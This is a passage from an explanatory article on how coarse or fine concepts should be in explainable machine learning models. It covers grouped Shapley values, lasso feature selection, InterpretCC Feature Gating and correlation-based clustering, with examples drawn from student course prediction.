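# How coarse or fine concepts should be in explainable models

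## Features, concepts and the two ways a grouping fails

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine learning that tries to make the predictions of complex models understandable to their users. A neural network that predicts whether a student will pass an online course may combine dozens of measurements about that student in ways that nobody can follow from its parameters. Many methods therefore describe the prediction through concepts, named units such as "regularity" or "video watching" that each stand for several measurements. A person or an algorithm has to decide how much each concept covers. Concepts that are too broad hide what mattered in a particular case, while overly narrow ones leave the reader with a list about as long as the raw data.

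For example, in *Meta Transfer Learning for Early Success Prediction in MOOCs*, Swamy, Marras and Käser (2022) turned the click records of students in 26 massive open online courses into 45 weekly measurements, and trained models to predict early in a course who would pass. The measurements include the number of video clicks, the average pause length, how long after a lecture's release the student watched it, and the time between attempts at the same quiz.

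### Basic terms

A feature is one input variable of a model, so each of the 45 measurements is a feature. A concept is a named unit of explanation that stands for a group of features, a region of an image, or a direction in the model's internal representation (the list of numbers a network computes from its input on the way to an answer). *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that covers most of the ways researchers use the word. It defines a concept as any function that takes an input and returns a number from 0 (the concept is absent) to 1 (it is present). "The picture contains wheels" and "the student watches lectures late" both fit. The definition puts no limit on size, so a function of one feature counts as a concept, and so does a function of all 45. Granularity, which is how much each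 concept covers, from little (fine) to a lot (coarse), is therefore a separate choice.

Some professions already have concepts at a familiar level of detail, and their vocabulary is more settled than any for click records. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing tissue images, lists structures that pathologists already recognise, including necrosis (dead tissue) and mitotic figures (dividing cells). Clinicians can directly audit an explanation that uses these concepts, but someone first has to label them in the training images.

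An attribution is a number stating how much a feature or group contributed to a prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the task as distributing credit or blame for one prediction among the inputs, relative to a reference point such as the average case. The best-known method, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. It is the average change in the prediction when a feature is added to those already included, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Sarpong and Commey's main claim is that no attribution is free of assumptions, because each method depends on choices such as what it means for a feature to be "absent". These choices greatly affect the result. In a comparison they cite of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Grouping adds another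 assumption about which features belong together.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a teacher may readily believe that a student is failing for lack of regular study hours when the model relied on quiz results. Kůr and colleagues analyse one way to measure faithfulness, which is to rebuild the model's output from the concepts alone and compare the result with the original output.

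A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-named concepts from the input and then predicts the outcome from those concepts. A knee X-ray model might first estimate whether there is a bone spur and then grade the arthritis. A person can correct a wrong concept, which is called an intervention, and the model then recomputes its output. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), replacing two predicted concepts with their true values cut the error on knee X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Because experts have limited time for corrections, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives the user a budget, a maximum number of concepts to correct per case. Granularity should matter under a budget, since the same number of corrections covers more of the model's evidence when the concepts are coarser.

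### Dividing n features into K groups

For models with tabular input, the simplest grouping is a partition, which divides n features into K groups so that each feature belongs to exactly one group. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) starts from a partition and computes one Shapley value per group instead of one per feature.

The two extreme partitions are useless as summaries. Suppose the average student has a 40 percent predicted chance of failing and one student has a 70 percent chance. The Shapley values of the groups always add up to the difference, here 30 points. With K = 1, the single group receives all 30 points, and the explanation only repeats the prediction. With K = n, every feature is its own group, and the reader gets 45 separate numbers. There are more than 10^40 other ways to partition 45 features. Jullum and colleagues state that no gold standard exists for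 choosing among groupings, and suggest explaining the same prediction under several of them. They also concede that a grouping can hide the contribution of a single feature, though they judge this risk small compared with the benefits when there are many features.

Some methods let groups overlap. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to form up to 20 groups for each input, each containing the 20 percent of features that score highest for that group. With all 20 groups in use, each feature is in four of them on average. A partition with a larger K has smaller groups on average, but a method that allows overlap can add groups without making any of them finer. According to the paper, models of this family are only as interpretable as the feature subsets they use, and this is also true of models that use partitions.

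In *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts*, Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2025) do not allow groups to overlap. Their InterpretCC models predict from a few selected features or groups, and when a feature belongs to only one group, it is clear whether the model used it. They tried several sources of groups for the student data, including OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 the feature descriptions and asked it to act as a learning scientist and sort them into "smaller groups of logical concepts". Its answer, printed in their supplement, has six groups.

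| GPT-4's group | Entries | What the features measure, in part |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction Patterns | 23 | clicks on videos and on problems, weekend clicks, time on problems, pauses, rewinds, playback speed |
| Video Engagement | 6 | share of the available videos that the student watched, replayed or interrupted |
| Study Patterns | 5 | number, length and spacing of online sessions |
| Competency and Learning Progress | 5 | quizzes passed in few attempts, work on the material of later weeks |
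| Temporal Engagement | 3 | delay in watching lectures, regularity of study hours |
| Assessment Behavior | 2 | time between attempts at a quiz, full marks on the first attempt |

The result is not quite a partition, because GPT-4 grouped only 44 of the 45 features and left out the ratio of weekend to weekday clicks. The name TotalClicksVideo appears twice under "Interaction Patterns" because two features with slightly different descriptions share it in the original list by Swamy, Marras and Käser.

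### Too coarse and too fine

Suppose a teacher is told that a student is predicted to fail and that "Interaction Patterns" mattered to the prediction. That label covers more than half of the model's inputs, so the teacher can't tell from it whether the student has trouble with videos or with problems, skips forward through lectures or keeps rewinding them, or clicks too much or too little. These possibilities call for different help. A student who spends almost no time on problems may need a push to practise, while one who keeps rewinding the same lecture may need a different explanation.

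Adding a number to the label would not fix this. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) explains that a score for a set of features measures what the set contributes as a whole, without dividing the credit among the features. A group score of +25 points could come from 25 points of evidence in one direction or, if contributions simply add, from +35 for neglected problems and −10 for steady work at weekends. In the second case, the score would not show the teacher the student's good habit.

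This grouping is too coarse because its largest concept contains so many features that a reader cannot tell which of them mattered. Checking faithfulness or accuracy does not reveal this problem. In InterpretCC, a group that the model does not select has no effect on the prediction, so it is true that the model used "Interaction Patterns", but an ordinary neural network combines the group's 23 entries in a way the reader cannot see. Across four courses, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy on students who passed and on those who failed) averaged 78.05 percent with GPT-4's groups, 77.57 percent with groups from learning-science research, and 75.56 percent with groups based on the papers that had proposed the features. These differences are smaller than the spread of the results. Swamy and colleagues advise users to group features that call for the same action. The prompt to GPT-4 did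 not include this advice, and "Interaction Patterns" does not follow it.

The same teacher could instead be given all 45 features separately, including the standard deviation of pause length and the frequency of backward seeks. Many of these features are closely related, such as total clicks, weekday clicks and weekend clicks. Jullum and colleagues point out that when features depend strongly on one another, their joint contribution spreads out into many small Shapley values. A student who hardly opens the videos would therefore show up as a dozen minor deficits, and the teacher would have to work out that a single habit lies behind them. The list is also longer than the ceiling of 32 concepts per explanation that earlier research proposed, according to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026). Such a grouping is too fine because its concepts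 are single features or fragments, so it no longer summarises anything.

A single grouping can be too coarse in some places and too fine in others. GPT-4's grouping puts only two entries in "Assessment Behavior", one of which measures how far a student gets full marks on the first attempt at a quiz. A similar entry, which measures whether the student gets full marks in few attempts, is in "Competency and Learning Progress", so a teacher interested in quiz results has to look in two places. The grouping from learning-science research keeps both entries under "Assessment". The number of groups is not enough to detect these problems. Six groups for 44 entries gives a reasonable-looking average of about seven, but one group has 23 entries and another has 2.

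The word "sparse" is used in two senses. In most of the literature, a sparse explanation uses few units, whatever their size. The version of InterpretCC that selects single features uses about a tenth of the 45 features for each student, so its explanations are sparse even though its units are as small as possible. People also call a grouping sparse when its groups contain too little, and dense when they contain too much. A grouping that is too sparse in this second sense can easily lead to explanations that use many units, because it takes many tiny groups to account for a prediction. "Coarse" and "fine" avoid this confusion because they refer only to how much each concept covers, which leaves "sparse" to mean few units.

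### What an expert needs from an explanation

An expert can check an explanation against the case, or act on it by correcting the model or treating the case. A teacher who learns that the model relied on a long delay in watching lectures can check the dates in the student's record, but one who is given only "Interaction Patterns" would not know which part of the record to look at. To correct the model, the expert needs a concept whose value they can judge and overwrite. A radiologist can say that there is no bone spur, but it is hard to see what a teacher would enter as the true value of "Interaction Patterns".

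Swamy and colleagues covered both uses in a survey of 56 teachers. The teachers rated explanations on criteria that included whether they could judge if the model deserved trust and whether they knew what feedback to give the student. They ranked these two criteria above completeness and conciseness.

Acting on an attribution carries a risk at any granularity. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attributions measure association and support causal conclusions only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. A high attribution for weekend clicks does not show that a student who starts clicking more at weekends will be more likely to pass.

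### Five views and three questions

Researchers have defended five answers to how much a concept should cover. Some keep features separate and show the reader only the few that decided the case. Others group features that move together in the data, so that credit for one habit is no longer split among near-duplicates. Others let experts choose the groups, so that each concept can match a distinction the experts already use in their work. Nested concepts give an overview first and finer detail on request. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends this order for doctors because clinical reasoning also moves from general impressions to specific evidence. Finally, some researchers take the concepts from the model itself, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a sum of a few items, called latents, from a large learned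 dictionary.

These views differ on three questions. The first, and most technical, is whether a grouped explanation still describes the model, since groups that make sense to a teacher may not match the combinations of features that the network uses. The second is how many concepts a person can follow before the explanation stops helping. The third is whether granularity changes what an expert does, since a teacher may much prefer six concepts to 45 features and still give the student the same advice.

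## The case for a few single features

The simplest option is to leave features ungrouped and shorten the explanation by selecting only a few. On this view, a list of 45 features is too long because most of them barely mattered for the student in question, and grouping them doesn't remove the irrelevant ones.

### What a single feature offers the reader

In one explanation that Swamy and colleagues showed to teachers, the model predicted that a student would fail a digital signal processing course. It used only two features: the average time between attempts at the same quiz and the total time spent on problems. A chart for each feature compared the student's weekly values with the averages for passing and failing students. Both features are exactly defined, so a teacher can check them against the course records, and each may point to one piece of advice.

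Even a small group of features is harder to use than a single feature. Another explanation relied on "Proactivity", a group of two features that measure how many videos from later weeks the student has watched and how long after their release the student watches lectures. The chart combined the two into one score. A low score could mean that the student watches lectures late, never works ahead, or both, and no entry in the records corresponds to the score.

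Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023) acknowledge in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* that a user can act on an explanation based on a few single features only if those features suggest an action. Time spent on problems suggests one, but the standard deviation of pause length probably doesn't.

### Selecting features with the lasso

The best-known way to keep only a few features is the lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. It fits a linear model, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the features. As *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (2024) sets out, the lasso finds the weights β that minimise

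(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

and then keeps the features whose weights are not zero. The first term is the average squared difference between the outcomes y and the predictions ŷ over n cases. The second is the sum of the absolute weights, multiplied by a number λ that the analyst sets. A larger λ generally gives a shorter list.

Ridge regression, an older method, penalises the sum of the squared weights instead. *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* explains the difference. The ridge penalty pushes each weight towards zero with a force proportional to the weight's size, so the push weakens as the weight shrinks. The lasso's push stays constant and can reduce a weight to exactly zero.

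Suppose three uncorrelated features on the same scale would have weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.08 without a penalty. With λ = 0.2, the lasso subtracts 0.10 from each and stops at zero, leaving 0.40, 0.20 and 0. Ridge regression divides each weight by 1.2, leaving about 0.42, 0.25 and 0.07, so all three features stay in the model.

The resulting list is not always short. In *Machine learning-enhanced modeling approach for optimally predicting household level food insecurity*, which used survey data from Ethiopia during the COVID-19 pandemic, ridge regression kept all 23 predictors and the lasso kept 16. Still, *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) recommends feature selection, including the lasso, as one way to deal with data that has too many features to explain one by one.

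### Selecting features for each case

The lasso produces one list for everybody, even though one student may be failing for lack of practice and another because they have fallen behind with the lectures. Feature Gating, the version of InterpretCC that works without groups, makes a new selection for each case. (Group Routing, the other version, switches whole groups on and off.) It has four steps:

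1. A discriminator network reads all the features and gives each one a score a. A score of 0 corresponds to a 50 percent probability of keeping the feature, and a score of 2 to 88 percent.
2. A technique called Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise to the score and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The formula is σ((a + g₁ − g₂)/τ), where g₁ and g₂ are random draws, τ is a setting that controls how sharply the values separate, and σ is the function that turns a score into a probability.
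3. The feature stays on if this value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise the model masks it.
4. A second network, the predictor, makes the prediction from the features that remain.

For example, with τ = 1, a feature with a score of 0.5 has a value of 0.62 without noise. This is below the threshold of 0.7, so the feature is off. If the noise adds 1 to the score, the value rises to 0.82 and the feature is on. The noise therefore switches borderline features on and off during training, so the model is trained both with and without them.

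An on/off switch is difficult to train because a small change in the score usually doesn't change the output. Swamy and colleagues therefore use the on/off values to compute the prediction and the smooth values to work out how to adjust the networks. They also add an absolute-value penalty on active features, like the lasso's. Nobody has to define groups, and the number of features can vary from case to case.

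The explanation lists the features that the predictor received, but it does not show how the predictor combined them or why the discriminator kept them. A feature that is off contributes nothing to the predictor's calculation, but its value may have affected which other features stayed on. Swamy and colleagues accept this because they think users can act on the features behind a prediction but not on the reasons for selecting them. That seems fair for a teacher who wants to help a student, but less so for an auditor who needs to know whether a particular feature had any influence.

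### How many features remain, and at what cost

Feature Gating drastically reduced the number of features only for the online courses, where it kept a tenth of the 45 features, or four or five per student. It kept 39.7 percent of the features in a breast cancer dataset, or about 12 of 30. In short extracts from film reviews, which averaged seven words and where each word counted as a feature, it kept 59.8 percent.

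The number of features left also depends on how much data the model has. In a separate test on the signal processing course, which started from 97 features, different versions of the penalty left averages of 2 to 13 features when the model had data from the first 40 percent of the course. With data from 60 percent of the course, they left 21 to 38.

Swamy and colleagues compared each gated model with an ordinary network that used all the features. The figures below show balanced accuracy for the four courses and plain accuracy for the rest, in percent, averaged over three training runs.

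| Data | All features | Feature Gating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course: digital signal processing | 82.81 | 90.75 | +7.94 |
| Course: geomatics | 72.96 | 71.92 | −1.04 |
| Course: household water treatment | 73.93 | 82.89 | +8.96 |
| Course: African cities | 74.90 | 77.80 | +2.90 |
| Breast cancer | 89.70 | 78.19 | −11.51 |
| News topics | 89.93 | 85.72 | −4.21 |
| Film reviews | 91.12 | 88.21 | −2.91 |
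| Synthetic data | 86.67 | 89.51 | +2.84 |

The four courses provide the best evidence for single features. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 76.2 to 80.8 percent, compared with 78.05 percent for the best set of groups. The researchers suggest that using a few features per student reduces noise. They report statistically significant gains in signal processing, water treatment and the synthetic data, but the synthetic result is doubtful because another of their tables lists 84.67 percent for the same model. The losses on news and film reviews are within the margin of error.

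Swamy and colleagues take the 11.5-point loss on breast cancer as a sign that accurate predictions in this dataset need more of the features. Older results suggest a different explanation. The dataset contains 30 measurements of cell nuclei for each of 569 cases, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995). The University of Wisconsin's *Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (WDBC)* reports that a single separating plane based on three features (worst area, worst smoothness and mean texture) reached an estimated accuracy of 97.5 percent and, by November 1995, had correctly diagnosed 176 new patients in a row. Three well-chosen features were therefore enough, so the problem probably lies in how gating selected or used its twelve. The loss is also imprecise, because each test set had only about 57 cases and 11.5 points correspond to six or seven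 of them.

### The problem of correlated features

The main objection to single features is one Jullum and colleagues raised about Shapley values, which split the credit for one habit between near-duplicates such as total clicks and weekday clicks. This split can change which feature ranks first.

*Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* explains that ridge regression gives each of k identical predictors 1/k of the weight that one of them would get alone. This happens because the penalty is squared. A single weight of 1.0 has a penalty of 1.0² = 1, while ten weights of 0.1 have a total penalty of only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Suppose a model contains ten near-copies of one signal with a total weight of 1.0, and an unrelated feature with a weight of 0.3. Each copy gets about 0.1, so the unrelated feature ranks first even though the shared signal has more than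 three times its weight. An explanation limited to features with weights above 0.2 would leave out the stronger signal.

The lasso has a different problem, which is that small chance variations in the data determine which of the ten copies it keeps. Its penalty is the same whether one copy carries the whole weight or all ten share it. Faletto and Bien (2022) proved in *Cluster Stability Selection* that when two features measure the same hidden quantity equally well, the lasso tends to select either one with equal probability. Once one is in the model, the other has little left to explain, and the next feature to enter is an unrelated one.

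Repeating the analysis does not solve this. Stability selection reruns the lasso on many random resamples of the data and keeps the features that the lasso selects often (*Semi-analytic approximate stability selection for correlated data in generalized linear models*, 2020). *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) summarises a result by Faletto and Bien for two highly correlated features and a less important third one. As the amount of data grows, the lasso selects each of the correlated features in about half of the resamples and the third in nearly all of them, so the least important feature looks the most reliable.

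Some instability is easier to fix because a larger sample helps. *S-LIME* (2021) reports an example from a simulation with three independent features and no noise. The order in which the features entered the lasso still varied in 20 percent of random samples, because two of them had similar weights (0.75 and 0.7).

A teacher could be confused if a model attributed a prediction to total clicks and, after retraining on a new term's data, attributed the same prediction for an identical student to weekday clicks. *Random lasso* (2011) points out that genes in one biological pathway are usually highly correlated and may all contribute to a process, but the lasso usually selects just one of them. A biologist who mistook the selected genes for the complete set would miss the others.

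More complex models have similar problems. *Machine learning analysis of pregnancy data enables early identification of a subpopulation* notes that random forests, which average many decision trees, spread importance thinly across correlated features. Boosting, which adds trees one after another, assigns it all to one feature, which may be less biologically relevant than the others.

Feature Gating probably shares the lasso's problem, since its penalty also discourages keeping a second feature that nearly duplicates the first. Swamy and colleagues checked whether gating finds the right features, and 94.84 percent agreed with the known pattern in their synthetic data. However, the features in that dataset are independent by design, so the test does not cover correlated ones.

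The researchers also acknowledge that gating stops being concise when all features matter equally. Their extreme example is a prediction that is the sum of every feature, all of them independent. If 45 such features vary equally, any five account for only 11 percent of the variation in the sum. The explanation then has to be either long or seriously incomplete.

### How defenders reply

Defenders of single features can answer that when several features are nearly the same, it hardly matters which one the reader sees. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) distinguishes "grouping selection", which keeps all the correlated features that help to predict, from "exclusive selection", which keeps only some of them because the rest may be redundant. For example, a teacher who already knows that a student's total clicks are low learns little more from the weekday clicks.

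Using only a few features can also reduce accuracy very little. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* simulated seven predictors, four of which had pairwise correlations of 0.8. The lasso could keep a random subset of those four, but its C-statistic (the probability that the model ranks a person who has the outcome above one who does not) was 0.868, compared with 0.872 for ridge regression. The lasso's typical error in predicted risk was somewhat larger, at 0.075 compared with 0.065.

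The case for leaving out a correlated feature is convincing when it nearly duplicates one that is kept, but less so when the two call for different actions. For example, students who watch lectures late may also tend to neglect the problem sets. If the explanation mentions only the late viewing, the prediction may be just as accurate, but the teacher will address only one of the two habits.

Unstable selection also has technical remedies. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* transforms the features to remove their correlations before applying the lasso, and proves that this makes selection more stable. However, the transformed features are generally mixtures of the original ones, so they lose some of the exact meaning that made single features attractive. A simpler option is to list close substitutes next to each selected feature, so the teacher knows that weekday clicks would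 have served equally well.

When every feature matters, groups would not necessarily work better than single features. Independent features share no underlying pattern, and a group name would only hide the separate facts. Molnar and colleagues similarly call it purposeless to interpret groups that no meaningful higher-level feature describes.

Diluted credit is harder to answer because ten near-copies do have a common source. A single lasso fit avoids the problem, since the copy it keeps carries most of the weight of 1.0 and ranks above the unrelated feature. But credit is diluted again when analysts count how often each feature is selected over many resamples. Molnar and colleagues advise interpreting dependent features jointly, and Faletto and Bien propose counting the selections of a whole correlated cluster together. Both approaches explain the model with groups of features rather than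 single ones.

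## The case for grouping features that move together

An explanation can combine features that carry the same information into one entry, and these features can be identified from the data. If students with many video clicks nearly always have many weekday video clicks too, the two features measure nearly the same thing. Reporting them together avoids splitting the credit between them.

Grouping matters most to a reader who needs to know whether a kind of information counts at all. Gouveia, Silva and Amancio (2026), in *Auditing automated research assessment*, examined which official criteria for a Brazilian research grant separate its levels. They measured the criteria over three time windows, which tends to produce correlated features. They rejected the lasso because its arbitrary choice among correlated features could make a useful criterion look useless. They shuffled blocks of features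 across researchers to create realistic noise, and kept a block only if it clearly outperformed the best of this noise. Publications, graduate supervision and management roles accounted for most of the signal, while several criteria that the regulations emphasise had no detectable effect.

Grouping also makes attributions depend less on how "absent" features are defined. One common method fills in an absent feature with values from random other cases. Replacing weekday clicks this way can create a student with 500 weekday clicks but only 200 clicks in total, so the attribution depends on how the model reacts to an impossible student. Another method uses only values that fit the features still present. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, proved that both methods give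 the same result for groups that are statistically independent of one another. Grouping also reduces computation. Exact Shapley values involve 2^45 combinations, or about 35 trillion, for 45 features, but only 64 for six groups.

### Building a tree of features

The usual way to find such groups is hierarchical clustering, which needs a distance between features. A common choice is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two features follow a straight line. The distance is 0 if they follow it exactly and 1 if they have no linear relationship. Taking the absolute value means that strong negative correlations also count as shared information. For example, the share of clicks made on weekdays determines the share made at weekends, so the distance between these two features is 0.

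The algorithm starts with each feature in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. With average linkage, the distance between two groups is the mean distance over all pairs that take one feature from each. The merges form a tree, called a dendrogram, and the height of each branching point is the distance between the groups that merge there.

Suppose total video clicks and weekday video clicks have a correlation of 0.95, and time on problems and problem clicks have a correlation of 0.90. Every correlation between a video feature and a problem feature is 0.50. The video features then merge at a height of 0.05, the problem features at 0.10, and the two pairs at 0.50. Cutting the tree at a given height keeps only the merges below it:

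| Cut height | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | four single features |
| 0.07 | the video pair and two single features |
| 0.20 | the video pair and the problem pair |
| 0.60 | one group of four |

The cut height therefore sets the granularity. Correlation alone does not determine where to cut, though the same two pairs look like the natural choice because any cut between 0.10 and 0.50 produces them. A teacher who only wants to know whether a student is active could use the group of four, while one interested in weekend study needs total and weekday clicks separately.

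The rule for measuring the distance between groups also matters. Single linkage uses the closest pair of features, so a chain of weak links can join features that have little in common. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) applied what amounts to single linkage to 258 learned units inside a driving model, linking units whose correlation reached a threshold and treating each connected set as a cluster. At a threshold of 0.20, 238 units fell into one cluster that mixed different driving situations. At 0.35 there were four main clusters, including ones for stopped left turns and fast straight driving, and these four kept most of their members at 0.40.

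Complete linkage avoids chains by measuring the distance between two clusters as the distance between their most distant features. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for analysing nucleotide sequences, uses it to ensure that any two features in a cluster have a rank correlation of at least 0.8 in absolute value. A threshold of 0.8 would divide the four student features into two pairs, but a threshold of 0.35 would put all four in one cluster.

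### Choosing where to cut

One option is to show the analyst every possible cut of the correlation tree. *Triplot* (Pękala, Woźnica and Biecek, 2021) shows the tree alongside the importance of each single feature and of the group formed at each merge. In its example, a random forest predicts the market value of football players. Ball control and dribbling, with a correlation of 0.95, had a joint importance of 3.83, while a group of six shooting and positioning skills, with correlations as low as 0.67, reached only 3.2. The plot shows where merging adds importance, but the analyst still decides by eye where to cut.

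Paillard, Collas and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction*, use a statistical test instead. They measure what a feature adds when the others are already known. In a linear model with two features whose correlation is ρ, this quantity is proportional to 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.50 leaves 75 percent of the importance the feature would have if it were uncorrelated, and a correlation of 0.95 leaves less than 10 percent. Two near-duplicates can therefore both look unimportant even if the pair is essential. The method works as follows:

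1. Build the tree of features.
2. For each group in the tree, replace its members' values with new ones that fit the remaining features, and measure how much the model's error rises.
3. Repeat this on several splits of the data and test whether the rise is reliably above zero.
4. Accept a group only if every larger group that contains it also passes.

The smallest groups that pass show how precisely the data can locate the importance. In brain scans of 856 people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, the left and right caudate (a structure deep in each half of the brain) had a correlation of 0.84. They passed as a pair, but neither passed on its own. The left and right hippocampi passed separately. The same explanation can therefore use coarser groups for some features than for others, which a single cut height does not allow.

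The test can fail when features are very highly correlated. It found nothing significant in brain-wave recordings with 442 features, all correlated above 0.9. Paillard and colleagues then added a rule that passes a group's importance down to its members. This selected 55 features that retained 96 percent of the full model's performance, but they have not proved that the rule controls false discoveries. More data also lets a test detect smaller effects, so the same model could get a finer explanation just because more cases were available, and that may not be the level of detail a reader needs.

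*Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) chooses the number of groups automatically by finding the partition whose group contributions add up most closely to the prediction, subject to a penalty. However, it groups features that interact in the model, and these need not be correlated. It also makes a new partition for each prediction, so a teacher could see different groups for different students.

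### Measuring a group's importance

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways to score a group. Grouped permutation shuffles the values of all the group's features together across cases and measures how much the model's error rises. For example, each student receives another student's complete set of click counts, so total clicks never fall below weekday clicks. When only one feature is shuffled, the model can still use the others. In *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS--WISE photometric classification* (2026), which classifies astronomical objects, three measurements of shape and size had a joint importance of 0.0021, but none scored above 0.0005 alone.

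Refitting trains a new model without the group and compares its error with the full model's. This takes longer, but it shows whether the other features can replace the group. A variant trains a model on the group alone and compares it with one that always predicts the average.

Grouped Shapley importance uses Shapley values to divide up the model's overall performance among the groups, whereas groupShapley explains a single prediction.

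These measures can give very different results. Au and colleagues simulated three groups of ten features. Groups A and B were near-copies that reflected one signal, and group C reflected an independent signal with half the weight. The scores below are average changes in the model's error.

| Group | Permuted together | Left out, model refitted | Used alone, model refitted | Grouped Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
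| A | 2.64 | −0.01 | 3.93 | 4.12 |
| B | 2.57 | 0.00 | 3.93 | 4.01 |
| C | 1.75 | 1.01 | 0.58 | 1.54 |

Leaving out either A or B alone does not hurt the model's performance, even though they carry the stronger signal, because each can replace the other. Refitting therefore helps decide whether to keep collecting some data, while permutation shows what the existing model relies on. The near-zero scores also show that grouping does not help if the groups are too fine. Clustering by correlation would have merged A and B, since each feature in B is almost identical to one in A.

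A group's score also depends on how closely its members are correlated. In another simulation, three groups had the same true influence but different internal correlations. With a random forest, the permutation scores of the most loosely correlated group averaged less than half those of the most tightly correlated one. The forest's first splits tended to use features from the tight group, so the scores may accurately reflect how much the model relies on each group but not the group's true influence. This is a problem for correlation clustering, which is designed to find tightly correlated groups.

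Larger groups often score higher, but dividing a group's score by its number of features can mislead. In one test, a group of six features, two of them relevant, was about twice as important as a group of two features, one of them relevant. Dividing by size would rank the smaller group higher, although the larger one contains more information. Au and colleagues suggest looking at each feature's own Shapley score and removing the features that contribute nothing.

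### Showing the direction of a group's effect

Au and colleagues' combined features effect plot can show a teacher whether a student clicks too much or too little, which an importance score cannot. The method first reduces the group to a weighted sum of a few features, chosen for their relationship with the outcome. For each case, it then copies that case's values for the whole group into every case and averages the model's predictions. In their illustration, copying one case's values into all six cases gives predictions of 0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which average 0.5. The case becomes a point with its weighted sum on the horizontal axis and 0.5 on the vertical axis.

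The points form a cloud because two cases can have the same sum but different values for the individual features. A narrow rising cloud suggests that the sum describes the group's effect well, while a wide one suggests that it hides important differences.

Choosing the weights according to the outcome mattered. Au and colleagues also tested an older plot whose weights reflect only how the features vary together. In almost half of 100 simulated samples, it showed a falling trend when the true trend was rising. Correlation can therefore be a poor way to summarise a group's effect even when it is a reasonable way to form the group.

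In one study, researchers predicted conscientiousness from smartphone data with 1,821 features, which they grouped by type of behaviour. App usage was the most important group on all their measures. Their plot showed that people who used weather apps more had higher predicted conscientiousness, which is far more specific than knowing that app usage matters.

### Concept Trees

Groups can also shape the explanation. *Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) explains a complex model with a small surrogate decision tree trained to imitate the model's predictions. Each branching point can combine several tests, all on features from the same group. A reader can follow the tree group by group ("labour market", then "output and income") or look at the exact tests at each branching point.

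Experts can define the groups, or an algorithm can form them from correlations. The algorithm adds a feature to a group only if the feature's correlation with every member is at least 0.9 in absolute value.

Renard and colleagues tested the method on 134 monthly indicators of the US economy. A random forest predicted with 82 percent accuracy whether unemployment would fall. They compared Concept Trees with TREPAN, an older surrogate tree that can mix any features in a node. The table shows fidelity, the percentage of new cases in which the surrogate agreed with the forest.

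| Maximum tests per node | Expert groups | Correlation groups | TREPAN, no groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 71 | 74 |
| 3 | 76 | 75 | 72 |
| 5 | 73 | 71 | 71 |

The standard deviations ranged from 2 to 9 points, and the researchers say the results are inconclusive. At best, grouping seems to reduce fidelity only slightly when a node can use several tests. With one test per node, it may reduce fidelity more, partly because a path through the tree can use each group only once.

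The clearest benefit appeared in the trees. After its first split, TREPAN used growth in civilian employment on one side and growth in non-farm employees on the other. The correlation groups showed that these features were nearly interchangeable, so the difference between the two sides was less meaningful than it looked. Renard and colleagues relied on expert judgement to assess readability and did not run a user study, so there is little evidence for their claim that Concept Trees are easier to understand.

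### Correlations miss some groups and vary between samples

Two features can depend strongly on each other and still have a correlation near zero. Miroshnikov and colleagues simulated seven features in three independent groups. One group contained a number and noisy versions of its square, its sine and its half. With a cut at 0.7, the correlation-based distance 1 − |r| linked only the number and its half. A distance based on mutual information, which measures how strongly two features depend on each other whatever the shape of the relationship, recovered all three groups.

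Grouping features by a non-linear measure of dependence may also improve faithfulness. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) found that groups formed with one such measure outperformed groups based on ordinary correlation, random groups and single features on four time-series datasets. Molnar and colleagues recommend using at least one non-linear measure alongside correlation.

Sampling error can also change which features are grouped. If the true correlation between two features is 0.50, a sample of 50 students will typically give a value between about 0.26 and 0.68. The features would then merge at a height between 0.32 and 0.74, so a cut at 0.60 would sometimes join them and sometimes not. With 5,000 students, the range narrows to between 0.48 and 0.52. Clustering doesn't use pass or fail results, so the sample can include students who have no results yet. Paillard and colleagues acknowledge that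 clustering adds randomness and suggest repeating it on random subsets and combining the results.

More data does not help when the relationship between features changes from course to course. Video clicks and problem work will be more closely correlated in a course that puts quizzes inside its videos than in one that keeps them separate. Analysts can recompute the groups for each course, but then a teacher who works on both has to learn two sets of concepts.

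### Clusters that mix different causes

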